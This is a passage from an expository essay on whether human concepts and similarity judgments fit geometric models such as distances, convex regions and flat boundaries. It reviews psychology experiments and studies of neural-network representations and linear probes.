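Even the brain may not get from receptor signals to perceived colour by a linear map. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) note in *Spaces in the Brain* that the signals from the eye's receptors form a cube, while colour as people judge it forms a double cone, two cones joined at the base. The colour circle has no counterpart in the receptors. An affine map can slant or flatten a cube but can't give it a round edge.

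A single direction in a network can still detect a bounded human concept. Suppose hues run from red at 0 through orange at 1 to yellow at 2, and people call everything between 0.5 and 1.5 orange. On that line, "orange" needs two cut-offs, as "lukewarm" did. But if a network represents each hue t by the pair (t, t²), the hues lie on a curve, and the single condition 2t − t² > 0.75 picks out exactly the orange ones. This is a linear probe with weights (2, −1), and it would classify every hue correctly even though people don't think of orange as one end of a scale.

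Researchers who look for concept directions sometimes acknowledge that they may miss concepts with nonlinear representations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which seeks to extract new concepts from a game-playing program, accepts this risk and describes its assumption of linearity as strong. It relies on the assumption because linear methods have worked on a wide range of concepts.

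### Convex regions inside networks

Researchers can measure whether networks have convex regions. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, did so in two ways. To measure Euclidean convexity, they took two inputs that a network assigned to the same class, such as two photos it labelled "zebra", and found their activations at some layer. They marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two activations, fed each point through the rest of the network, and counted how many the network still labelled "zebra".

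The other measure, graph convexity, allows for activations that lie on a curved surface, which a straight line would leave. The researchers linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest chain between two zebras. The score is the share of inputs along the chain that the network also labelled "zebra". A crescent-shaped class can score high on this measure and low on the Euclidean one. If a class forms two separate clumps and the shortest chain between them passes through another class, it can score low on graph convexity but high on the Euclidean measure.

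They applied both measures to networks for five kinds of data: photos in 1,000 classes, movement readings from wrist sensors, recordings of spoken digits, posts from 20 online newsgroups, and images of eight types of blood cell. Convexity was well above chance in all five, though far from perfect in many layers. For the movement data, for instance, Euclidean convexity started at about 80% in the first layer they examined. The two measures had a correlation of 0.57, so they overlap only partly.

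Fine-tuning, which means training a network further on a particular task, generally made the regions more convex. If convex concepts are easier to learn, a class's convexity before fine-tuning should predict how well the network recognises it afterwards. It did so weakly, with correlations of 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so either measure accounts for only about 5% of the variation between classes.

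Tětková and colleagues prove that a standard classifier's design guarantees Euclidean convexity in the last layer, so finding it there is no evidence about what the network has learned. The classifier ends by computing one linear score per class and choosing the highest. If "zebra" has the highest score at two points, it also has the highest score everywhere on the straight line between them, for much the same reason that nearest-prototype regions are convex. Even an untrained network of this kind therefore has a convexity score of 100%. The design probably also explains part of the effect of fine-tuning, since training on a set of labels pushes the earlier layers toward representations that suit a final step with convex regions. The results from the early and middle layers are more informative, as are those for graph convexity, which stayed below 100% even in the last layer.

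The regions in this study also come from the network. To study how the network makes decisions, Tětková and colleagues defined each class by the labels it gave, including its mistakes. A network could therefore have convex regions that cut across the categories people use. A later study of image models, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), found that convexity was correlated with how well a model's representations agreed with human behaviour.

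## Whether judged similarity behaves like distance

Nearly all the geometry discussed so far relies on distance. Multidimensional scaling turns ratings of dissimilarity into distances, and the nearest-prototype rule compares distances. Researchers also measure the similarity of two words by the cosine between their vectors, which is closely related to distance. If people's judgements break the rules that every distance must obey, no arrangement of points can reproduce those judgements exactly.

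Mathematicians require three things of a distance d:

1. Minimality: everything is at distance 0 from itself, and no distance is below 0.
2. Symmetry: d(A, B) = d(B, A).
3. The triangle inequality: d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C), so a detour through B is never a short cut.

These requirements are weak. For example, we can satisfy all three by putting every pair of different things at distance 1.

### Tversky's case against the axioms

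Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned all three metric axioms. Minimality implies that all objects are equally similar to themselves. But when people judge whether two stimuli are the same, they recognise some identical pairs more reliably than others. In some recognition experiments, they identify an object as a different one more often than as itself. Tversky acknowledges that these results count against minimality only if such errors measure similarity.

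Tversky's evidence against symmetry is more direct. People say that an ellipse is like a circle, but seldom that a circle is like an ellipse. To test whether similarity judgements are also asymmetric, he gave Israeli students 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico. For each pair, 69 students chose between two phrasings, and most always made the less prominent country the subject. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated how similar one country was to the other on a 20-point scale, with the order reversed between the groups. Ratings were reliably higher when the prominent country came second.

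The asymmetry is small, though. In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati found an average asymmetry of 0.42 points on a 20-point scale, and 0.63 when other students rated how different the countries were. Tversky calls symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts.

Psychologists had usually attributed asymmetries in tasks like word association to response bias, a tendency to favour some answers whatever the question. "Tiger" may come to mind more readily than "leopard" just because it is a more common word. To avoid this bias, Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters on a noisy screen and asked 32 people only whether the two were the same. One letter, known in advance, was the standard. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

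Even similarity judgments about colours, the best case for the geometric view, show some asymmetry. Eleanor Rosch fixed one colour at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place a second at a distance that matched how different the two felt. People put an off-red closer to a fixed pure red than they put a pure red to a fixed off-red.

Distance also implies that the more similar of two pairs is the less different one. Tversky and Gati asked 30 students which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another 30 which was more different. About 67% of the first group chose East and West Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as more similar, and 70% of the second group chose the two Germanys as more different. If difference were simply the opposite of similarity, the two percentages would add up to 100%. Over 20 sets of countries, their sum averaged 113.5%. This departure is real,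 but we shouldn't exaggerate it, because ratings of similarity and difference for the 21 pairs in the other study had a correlation of −0.98.

### The contrast model

Tversky's alternative describes an object as a set of features instead of a point. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A and B are the sets of features of a and b, A ∩ B contains the features they share, and A − B contains those that only a has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky supposes that people focus on the subject of a comparison, so its features count for more, which makes α larger than β.

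Tversky and Gati note that a toy train is quite similar to a real train, but a real train is less similar to a toy one. Suppose the two share 4 features, the toy has 1 of its own, the real train has 6 of its own, and f counts features. Take invented weights of θ = 1 for shared features, α = 0.5 for features that only the first train in the comparison has, and β = 0.2 for features that only the second has. The similarity of the toy to the real train is then 4 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 2.3, and the similarity of the real train to the toy is 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8.

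The contrast model has some support from features that people list themselves. Tversky asked 40 people to write down the characteristics of 12 vehicles, and 48 others to rate how similar the vehicles were. The number of features two vehicles shared correlated 0.68 with their rated similarity. But the model has three free weights and leaves open what counts as a feature, so it can fit a wide range of results after the fact. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the model's formula so that a neural network can learn it by ordinary training.

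### Testing the triangle inequality

Tversky challenges the triangle inequality with an example based on one by William James, not with an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because their politics are similar, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He cautions that such examples "do not necessarily refute the triangle inequality".

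The triangle inequality concerns sums, and a ranking of similarities doesn't determine any sums. Suppose we score the dissimilarities of the three pairs among three items as 1, 1 and 5, which breaks the inequality because 1 + 1 is less than 5. Adding 10 to each score gives 11, 11 and 15, which keep the same order but satisfy the inequality. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025) prove in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* that whenever a symmetric measure fits such a ranking, some true distance fits it too. But rankings alone can rule out symmetry. If people find A more like B than like C, B more like C than like A, and C more like A than like B, no symmetric measure can fit their judgments.

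A test of the triangle inequality therefore needs a rule for turning ratings into distances. The usual choice is Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, which says that similarity falls exponentially with distance (s = exp(−d) in suitable units). The generalisations Douven's students made from one mammal to another followed a curve of this shape. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) also supports the law, with 605,019 human judgements of natural images.

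Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, combined Shepard's law with the triangle inequality. Start with

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

Changing the signs reverses the inequality:

−d(A, C) ≥ −d(A, B) − d(B, C).

Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product:

s(A, C) ≥ s(A, B) × s(B, C).

Suppose someone rates the similarity of A and B at 0.7 and that of B and C at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. If similarity falls exponentially with distance, the triangle inequality requires the similarity of A and C to be at least 0.42, so a rating of 0.3 would violate it. Some psychologists instead use a bell-shaped curve, s = exp(−d²), which lowers the minimum to about 0.18 and would allow a rating of 0.3. Yearsley and colleagues prefer the exponential because the evidence for the bell curve comes from people with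 long training on stimuli that are easy to confuse.

The researchers tested the rule on 431 people recruited online. Each person saw either 19 triplets of countries or 21 triplets of other things, and rated the similarity of each pair in a triplet from 1 to 9. The researchers had picked triplets in which the middle item should resemble both of the others, such as razor, knife and fork. Someone who answers at random breaks the rule 25% of the time, so the researchers looked for triplets in which significantly more than 25% of people broke it. They found 4 among the countries and 10 among the other triplets. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4% of people broke the rule. The highest share was 59.4%, for razor, knife and fork, and most people broke the rule in only two of the 40 triplets.

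A rating of 1 becomes a similarity of 0 after rescaling, which can make a violation impossible. When the researchers left out such ratings, the counts became 3 of 19 and 14 of 21, and the result for countries was no longer statistically significant. So people do sometimes violate the rule, as Tversky suspected. The researchers chose triplets that seemed likely to produce violations, so we don't know how often people violate the rule in general.

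### Replies that keep the space

A defender of geometric models can keep the points and change how their positions determine similarity. In 1978, Carol Krumhansl proposed that apparent distance also depends on how crowded the space is around each item:

D(a, b) = d(a, b) + u δ(a) + v δ(b),

where δ is the local density and u and v are weights. If u is larger than v, an item in a crowded region seems further from an isolated item than the isolated item seems from it. The formula also allows for failures of minimality, because the apparent distance from a to itself is (u + v) δ(a), which varies from item to item.

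However, the density terms can't account for violations of the triangle inequality. They add (u + v) δ(B) more to the detour from A to C through B than to the direct route, which makes the detour even longer by comparison. For these cases, Krumhansl separately suggested that people compare things within a subspace made up of the dimensions those things share. Cuba and Russia, for example, are close if politics is the only dimension. Yearsley and colleagues object that her theory doesn't specify when people use a subspace, or which one.

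In Robert Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model, an influential theory of how people classify things, attention weights can stretch or shrink each dimension. If the first axis is location and the second is politics, Jamaica might be at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and Russia at (1, 1). The distance between Jamaica and Cuba is 0 for someone who attends only to location, and the distance between Cuba and Russia is 0 for someone who attends only to politics. Jamaica and Russia are 1 apart in both cases, so the triangle inequality fails if attention shifts this way from pair to pair. Yearsley and colleagues call this explanation post hoc unless something independent fixes the weights. A linear explanation followed by an ordinary distance also can't account for the failure this way, because a linear map uses the same weights for every comparison.

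Nosofsky's models can produce asymmetry by multiplying a symmetric similarity by a bias. The letter experiment is hard to explain by a bias towards particular answers, because the mistaken answer was "same" in both conditions. A bias attached to the letters could still fit the results.

These repairs have more in common with Tversky's model than the dispute suggests. If the prominence of a set of features is the sum of the prominence of its members, his formula can be rearranged as

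S(a, b) = (θ + α + β) f(A ∩ B) − α f(A) − β f(B).

For the toy train, this gives 1.7 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.3, as before. The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one object, like Krumhansl's density terms. If we write each object as a list of 0s and 1s, one for each feature, then f(A ∩ B) is a weighted inner product of the two lists. An analyst with a reliable probe for every relevant feature could therefore compute Tversky's similarities, including their asymmetries, from a network's activations. Tversky's objection to treating similarity as distance does not necessarily rule out linear methods.

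In 2013, Pothos, Busemeyer and Trueblood proposed a model that keeps a vector space but replaces distance with projection. Each concept is a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and concepts that people know more about have more dimensions. The model computes the similarity of A to B by projecting a vector that represents a person's state of mind onto A, projecting the result onto B, and squaring the length of the final vector. If A and B are lines and the starting vector is suitable, the similarity is cos² of the angle between them.

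Suppose Jamaica lies along a "Caribbean" axis, Russia along a "communist" axis at right angles to it, and Cuba halfway between them. Cuba's similarity to each of the other two is cos² 45° = 0.5. Under the exponential rule, the similarity of Jamaica and Russia would then have to be at least 0.25, but it is 0.

Asymmetry can arise when the subspaces have different dimensions. Suppose a line represents North Korea, and a plane tilted slightly away from that line represents China. A vector on the line keeps most of its length when projected onto the plane. But a vector in the plane can lose all its length when projected onto the line, because it can be at right angles to the line.

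Yearsley and colleagues, who include Pothos, say their results further support this model. They admit that nobody yet knows how to work out the right number of dimensions for each concept, which gives the model some of the flexibility they criticise in its rivals. Still, the model clearly shows that people's similarity judgments can violate the distance axioms even if concepts are represented in a vector space.

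### Cosine and word association

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't reproduce asymmetric judgements. It can, however, break the exponential rule, as in the example with Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, where the cosines are about 0.71, 0.71 and 0. The triangle inequality limits cosines through the angles, because the angle between A and C can't exceed the sum of the angles between A and B and between B and C. This limit is weak when the two higher cosines are moderate. If they are 0.7 and 0.6, the third can be as low as −0.15, but if both are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. Yearsley's results therefore count against distance with an exponential curve, but against cosine only where the two higher similarities are very high.

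Word associations often don't behave like distances. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, used data from 6,000 people who wrote down the first word that came to mind for each of a set of cues. "Asteroid" and "belt" are closely connected, and so are "belt" and "buckle", but "asteroid" and "buckle" are not. For more than 85% of the pairs in the data, the association was at least ten times as strong in one direction as in the other.

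To give word vectors a better chance, Nematzadeh and colleagues replaced cosine with a probability. The probability of answering w₂ to the cue w₁ was exp(w₁ · w₂) divided by the sum of that quantity over all possible answers. This measure is asymmetric because each cue has its own sum. The vectors still didn't produce the pattern of two strong links and a very weak third, but a topic model, which describes words by the subjects they tend to occur in, did. Free association is different from similarity, though. People answer "belt" to "asteroid" because they know the phrase, not because they think the two things are alike.

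*Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) defines the similarity between two words as the probability that a linear classifier, trained on word vectors, confuses one with the other. This measure is asymmetric even though the method is linear. The classifier is more likely to mistake "cat" for "animal" than "animal" for "cat".

### Relations as differences between vectors

In 1973, Rumelhart and Abrahamson extended the geometric view from similarity to relations. They proposed that people solve "A is to B as C is to what?" by adding the difference B − A to C. If "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 3) and "king" at (4, 1), the answer should be at (4, 3), the fourth corner of a parallelogram. The method assumes that concepts can be added and that a direction stays the same in every context.

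Some relations can't be represented by always adding the same vector. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, give the example of opposites. If adding v takes "possible" to "impossible", then adding v should also take "impossible" to "possible", since each is the opposite of the other. Then v equals −v, so v is zero and the two words must be at the same point.

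Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, had people rate how similar the relations in two pairs of words were, for more than 5,000 comparisons covering ten types of relation. They compared the ratings with the cosine between the pairs' difference vectors in two sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe. The match was best for relations like that between farmer and tractor, and there was no match for contrasts or near-synonyms. For near-synonyms, this is probably because the difference vectors are short and point in no particular direction.

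Chen and colleagues also found that judgements about relations break the distance axioms. In a test of symmetry, about 50 people rated each of 500 comparisons in each order. The order made a significant difference in 77 of them, where chance alone would give about 25. People rated "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" as fairly alike in that order (4.76 out of 7) but not in the reverse order (2.36). Perhaps people who see "angry : smile" first think that an angry person doesn't want to smile, and then apply the same idea to an exhausted person and running, whereas people who see "exhausted : run" first think that running makes people tired.

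To test the triangle inequality, the researchers wrote twelve triads of word pairs, such as "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". The middle pair made a good analogy with each of the others, with average ratings of 5.44 and 5.43 out of 7, but the outer pairs made a poor analogy with each other, at 2.99. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings are about 0.74, 0.74 and 0.33, and the exponential rule would require the last to be at least 0.55. The word vectors showed no such pattern. As in Yearsley's study, the researchers had designed the triads to produce violations.

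### How well vector arithmetic solves analogies

Early successes with "king − man + woman = queen" made parallelograms look more general than they are. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the larger of the two analogy tests that Lee and colleagues cite. In the older test, countries and their capitals made up 57% of the questions about meaning. The new one had 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on the new one. The vectors did better on inflections, such as "student : students", than on most relations of meaning. A model built from word counts answered 77% of the questions about capitals correctly and practically none about animals and their shelters, such as "fox : den".

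Vectors may encode a relation in a form that subtraction can't retrieve, so a low score doesn't prove that the relation is missing. A high score can also mislead. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that the usual test doesn't distinguish consistent differences between vectors from the closeness of related words. The point B − A + C often lies nearest to one of the words in the question, so the expected answer comes out nearest only because testers exclude those words.

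Feucht and colleagues tried the same arithmetic on activations in Llama-2-7b, a language model from 2023. The nearest word was the right one 47% of the time for the raw activations and 80% of the time after they multiplied the activations by a fixed matrix, built from the parts of the model that copy word meanings. This is evidence that a linear map, such as this matrix, can expose relations that irrelevant information obscures. The task was fairly easy, though, because the only candidates were the words in each test.

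*Parallelograms revisited*, by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, tested whether people's own analogies form parallelograms. When people completed analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", parallelograms predicted their most popular answers fairly well, but a much simpler rule, choosing a word similar to C, predicted the full range of answers better.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, reply that people may recognise good analogies better than they produce them. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models and had people rate analogies completed by models and by humans. People tended to rate a model's answers higher than the human ones when they fitted the parallelogram better, but not when they were more similar to C.

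This defence of the theory is fair but limited. With GloVe vectors, fit to the parallelogram had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings, so it accounts for less than 4% of their variation. Liu and colleagues also measured the fit using differences between activations inside four of the language models. These models wrote good analogies, but the fit inside them predicted people's ratings less well, with standardised effects between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe.

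### Which claims the violations affect

The violations count against structure claims that treat a plain distance or a cosine as human similarity. If the vectors for "butcher" and "surgeon" have a cosine of 0.8, that number can't match both how similar people judge a butcher to be to a surgeon and how similar they judge a surgeon to be to a butcher, unless the two judgements are equal. Anyone making such a claim has to specify which judgement the number should match and how the vectors' positions determine it. Ignoring the order of comparison would introduce little error for ratings of countries but a great deal for word association.

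Whether a probe can detect stripes doesn't depend on judged similarity behaving like distance, because the probe needs only people's labels. Grading how striped images are means comparing each image with the concept "striped", always in that direction, so it doesn't matter if people's similarity judgments between two objects are asymmetric.

The nearest-prototype rule also compares in one direction only, from the new item to each prototype. The rule has problems if prototypes differ in prominence and the item's similarity to each one is multiplied by that prototype's own bias. With the bell-shaped curve, unequal biases shift the boundary between two categories but leave it flat. With Shepard's exponential curve, they bend the boundary into a hyperbola, and the category with the larger bias is no longer convex.

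## Whether human categories can be divided by a flat boundary

Two categories are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them without error. If people sorted things by straight-line distance from a prototype, and counted every distance equally, any two of their categories would be linearly separable. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people learn linearly separable categories more easily than others, and whether they can learn the others at all. If people could learn only linearly separable categories, their concepts would have the same form as a linear probe's.

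### Exactly one of two features

Shapes that are either black or white and either triangular or square can be plotted with x = 1 for black and 0 for white, and y = 1 for triangles and 0 for squares. The four kinds of shape then lie at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the black shapes from the rest, or the black triangles (x + y > 1.5), or the shapes that are black, triangular or both (x + y > 0.5).

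No straight line can separate the shapes with exactly one of the two features from the rest. The members of this category are the black squares at (1, 0) and the white triangles at (0, 1), and the non-members are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear score at the midpoint between two points is the average of their scores, so if both members score above the threshold, their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), does too. But this is also the midpoint between the non-members, so if they both score below the threshold, it must score below the threshold as well.

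Some everyday concepts have this pattern, which logicians call "exclusive or". For example, an answer to a yes-or-no question is insincere if either the answer or the speaker's belief is "yes", but not both.

Adding a third coordinate solves the problem. Let z be the product xy, which is 1 for black triangles and 0 for everything else. The score x + y − 2z is then 1 for both members and 0 for both non-members, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The category still contains the same shapes, so whether a category is linearly separable depends on the coordinates.

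A linear map can't supply the missing coordinate. If it made the category separable, we could fold its weights into the probe's, so the category would already have been separable without it. The product has to come from a nonlinear step, and neural networks have many of those.

### Six types of category

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published the experiment that most later work builds on. They used eight items that varied in three two-valued features, such as shape, colour and size, and put four items in each of two categories. There are 70 ways to choose the four items in the first category, but these reduce to six types of problem if it doesn't matter which feature plays which role.

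The original study had only six participants. In *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated it with 120 students, who each learned two of the six types. Students chose a category for each shape shown on a screen, and the computer then gave the right answer. Training ended after four consecutive rounds of eight shapes without a mistake, or after 400 trials.

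| Type | Example of one category (the other contains the rest) | Linearly separable? | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | Yes | 1.0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | No | 3.2% |
| III | Small squares and large white shapes | No | 6.1% |
| IV | Shapes with at least two of the features black, triangular and large | Yes | 6.5% |
| V | Squares, but with the small white triangle in place of the small white square | No | 7.5% |
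| VI | Shapes with one or all three of the features black, triangular and large | No | 14.3% |

Type II is the exactly-one category with size added as an irrelevant feature. Students made about half as many errors on it as on Type IV, even though a flat boundary can divide Type IV but not Type II. They mastered Type II in an average of 85 trials, compared with 127 for Type IV. Type IV did not differ significantly from Types III and V, which no flat boundary can divide.

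Shepard and his co-authors suggested that people did well on Type II because they could ignore size, while Types III, IV and V require attention to all three features. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested this idea with colours that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, dimensions that people find hard to attend to separately. They gave each of the six types to 48 students. This time Type IV was easier than Type II, whichever dimension was irrelevant.

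A preference for flat boundaries could explain the reversal, but not why Type III was also significantly easier than Type II, since neither of those is separable. A better explanation is that students couldn't ignore the irrelevant dimension. Nosofsky and Palmeri fitted a model in which people classify by similarity to remembered examples and can learn which dimensions to attend to. The model fitted best with this learning switched off, and it then put all six types in the right order of difficulty.

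### Prototypes against remembered examples

That model is an exemplar model, a type that doesn't use prototypes. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed an early version, in which people remember individual examples and a new item brings to mind the examples most like it. Each feature on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by a number s between 0 and 1. The probability of putting an item in category A is its total similarity to the remembered members of A, divided by its total similarity to all remembered examples.

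Multiplying the similarities on individual features allows one difference to outweigh many resemblances. Medin and Schaffer point out that a mannequin resembles a person in several ways, yet people don't consider it one.

The model can learn the exactly-one category. Suppose s is 0.2 for both features and someone has seen all four shapes. A black square has a similarity of 1 to the remembered black square and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the white triangle, so its total similarity to its own category is 1.04. It differs from each of the two non-members in one feature, so its total similarity to them is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The probability of a correct answer is therefore 1.04/1.44, or 72%. A prototype model performs at chance, because the average member and the average non-member are both at (0.5, 0.5).

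In *Linear separability in classification learning*, Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) tested the two theories against each other in four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability was a major constraint. The fourth experiment compared a separable pair of categories with a non-separable pair, with three members in each category. We can illustrate the design with shapes. In the separable pair, each member of one category has exactly one of the features black, triangular and large, and each member of the other has exactly two. In the non-separable pair, one category contains both large squares and the small white triangle, and the other contains both small black shapes and the large white triangle.

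The design keeps the average number of shared features the same in both pairs, within categories and between them. But only the non-separable categories contain nearly identical members, such as the two large squares. With s at 0.2, Medin and Schaffer's formula gives 78% correct answers for the non-separable pair and 73% for the separable pair. Prototype theory instead predicts that the separable pair will be easier.

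The two groups of learners did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence, as Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) explain in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*. Each group had only 16 people. They saw photos of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and smile, and never saw the same photo twice. Only 11 of the 32 people reached the standard of two error-free rounds. Those learning non-separable categories got 65% of their answers right, which they could have achieved by looking at a single feature.

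### Larger categories and a replication

Smith, Murray and Minda objected in *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) that most of these studies used small categories that were hard to tell apart. People can memorise six items individually without forming any idea of a category. When Smith and colleagues repeated earlier studies with larger and more distinct categories, they found signs that prototypes and linear separability had more influence. Rosedahl and Ashby, in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty* (2022), count the study as favouring neither side, because separable and non-separable categories were equally hard to learn. But they note that participants did badly on the exceptions that made a category non-separable, as one would expect if participants were using a flat boundary.

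Blair and Homa found a clearer advantage in 2001 for categories that flat boundaries can separate. Their participants learned four categories at once, with three or nine patterns in each. The separable categories were easier to learn, and more participants seemed to use flat boundaries when the categories were large. An exemplar model couldn't account for many of the results. Rosedahl and Ashby think the finding needs confirmation, partly because linear separability is harder to define with four categories.

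Levering and colleagues retested the small categories from the 1981 experiment with 270 students, simple geometric shapes and 25 rounds of training. The non-separable pair was easier. Students got 80.6% of answers right on it during training, compared with 74.5% on the separable pair, and 92.3% compared with 83.8% in a test afterwards. If the true difference is that large, the 1981 experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

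Each of the non-separable categories had one exception that was closer to the other category's prototype than to its own. A learner who sorted by nearest prototype would get both exceptions wrong, but only 3 of the 126 students in that group got both wrong in the final test.

The results for the separable pair are even harder to reconcile with prototype theory. The two prototypes, the shape with none of the three features and the shape with all of them, appeared only in the test. Anyone who had learned the two-out-of-three rule would sort them correctly, but students did so only 54% of the time, no better than chance. The same was true of students who made no mistakes on the training shapes. They had learned the categories, apparently without using a flat boundary, even though one can divide them.

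There were only six shapes, so some students may have memorised them, as Smith, Murray and Minda would suspect. Levering and colleagues reply that pure memorisation would make both pairs equally hard. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, a 2021 study, points the other way. People scored 73.5% on linear tasks and 58.9% on nonlinear ones, but they always did the linear tasks last, so they may have scored higher on them because they had had more practice.

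### Whether the learner's strategy matters

Rosedahl and Ashby suggest that these results conflict because people use different strategies for different tasks, and linear separability might affect only some of those strategies. The studies that favoured non-separable categories, or found no difference, mostly used features with two values, such as black and white. Those that favoured separable categories used features that vary continuously.

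When features have two values, people can look for a rule they can put into words. Jacob Feldman found that such categories are harder to learn the longer their shortest rule is. Rosedahl and Ashby apply this to the small categories in Levering's study, where the shortest rule has a length of 5 for the non-separable pair and 8 for the separable pair. The shorter rule, rather than the boundary, may therefore explain the advantage of the non-separable pair. Types III, IV and V all have rules of length 6, which fits their similar error rates.

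Rosedahl and Ashby studied a task without an easy verbal rule. They showed 120 students discs with stripes that varied in width and angle. The correct category depended on both together, which is hard to put into words because width and angle have no common unit. A straight line divided the categories for one group of 40, and a curve divided them for another. The researchers matched these two tasks on a measure of difficulty based on how similar the discs were within and between categories. A third group had the same straight boundary as the first, but its categories were stretched out along the boundary.

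After 500 practice trials, the first two groups were almost equally accurate. The third group made errors 32% of the time, compared with 23% for the first. Spreading out the members of a category made it harder to learn, but bending the boundary did not.

Some students may have been guessing or using a simple rule, so the researchers also looked at the 75 who seemed to judge by overall similarity. In this subset, accuracy was 85% for the straight boundary, 82% for the curve and 77% for the stretched categories. The three-point gap between the straight and curved boundaries was not significant, but with 23 and 29 people in the two groups, the test could easily have missed a small disadvantage for curves.

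Rosedahl and Ashby raised the possibility that separability matters for some strategies, but found no effect for either of the two they examined. They leave open whether it matters for a third, in which people compare items with a prototype. Blair and Homa's task may have encouraged this strategy, because it used patterns that experimenters make by randomly distorting a prototype, such as an arrangement of dots. People might learn these patterns through a form of memory that makes an image easier to process after they have seen a similar one.

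Rosedahl and Ashby also discuss a 1986 experiment in which Wattenmaker and others described four things a person had done and asked participants to assign the person to one of two categories. Non-separable categories were easier to learn when the four actions concerned different traits, but separable categories were easier when all four concerned the same trait, such as honesty. People may treat each honest act as more evidence for the same conclusion and add the evidence up. The result also suggests that flat boundaries suit some of the concepts people care about most, though it comes from a single experiment on learning artificial categories.

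### Photographs of natural categories

Categories invented for laboratory experiments may be a poor guide to categories like "bird" and "ship", which people learn over years from thousands of examples. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (*Capturing human categorization of natural images*, 2020) collected 511,400 choices from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 small, blurry photos into ten categories, such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks. About 50 people judged each photo, so the data show how answers were split as well as which was most popular.

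Applying a prototype or exemplar model to a photo requires coordinates for the photo. Battleday and colleagues tried five sets of coordinates. Two came from image classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet, and one from a network trained without category labels. The other two were the raw pixels and a hand-designed description of local features.

The exemplar model compared each photo with all 1,000 photos in each category. The prototype models compared it with one average per category. The "linear" version weighted the dimensions the same way for all ten categories, which makes every boundary flat. The "quadratic" version used separate weights for each category, which allows curved boundaries.

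The choice of coordinates mattered much more than the choice of model. Every model predicted people's choices well with coordinates from the two classifiers and poorly with the other three sets. Within each set, the linear and quadratic prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model, even though many laboratory studies had favoured exemplar models.

The two best sets of coordinates come from networks that engineers had trained to separate these same ten categories with flat boundaries, so a model with flat boundaries was bound to do fairly well on them. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that prototype models also matched exemplar models on pixels and hand-designed features, which nobody had optimised for flat boundaries. This reply is partly convincing, but both models predicted people's choices poorly on those features, so the tie is weak evidence about people.

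They also ran simulations to test whether the number of dimensions could explain the tie. They built artificial categories from clouds of random points, using one cloud for each simple category and two for each complex one. They trained a prototype model and an exemplar model on some points, tested both on new points, and averaged the results over 300 sets of categories for each condition. With complex categories and few dimensions, the exemplar model began to outperform the prototype model as the number of training points grew. With many dimensions and plenty of training points, the two did equally well.

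The exactly-one pattern helps to explain why. If four clouds sit at the corners of a square and opposite corners belong to the same category, both categories have their average at the centre, and a prototype model does no better than chance. If the clouds instead sit in three dimensions, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron with edges of length 1, each cloud is 0.5 from the average of its own category and about 0.87 from the average of the other, so the nearest prototype is always the right one. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, randomly placed clouds tend to be about equally far from one another, like the corners of the tetrahedron.

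The success of exemplar models with three features is therefore weak evidence about photos that need hundreds of dimensions. When flat boundaries succeed in hundreds of dimensions, this may be due more to the space than to the categories.

### How many labellings a flat boundary can produce

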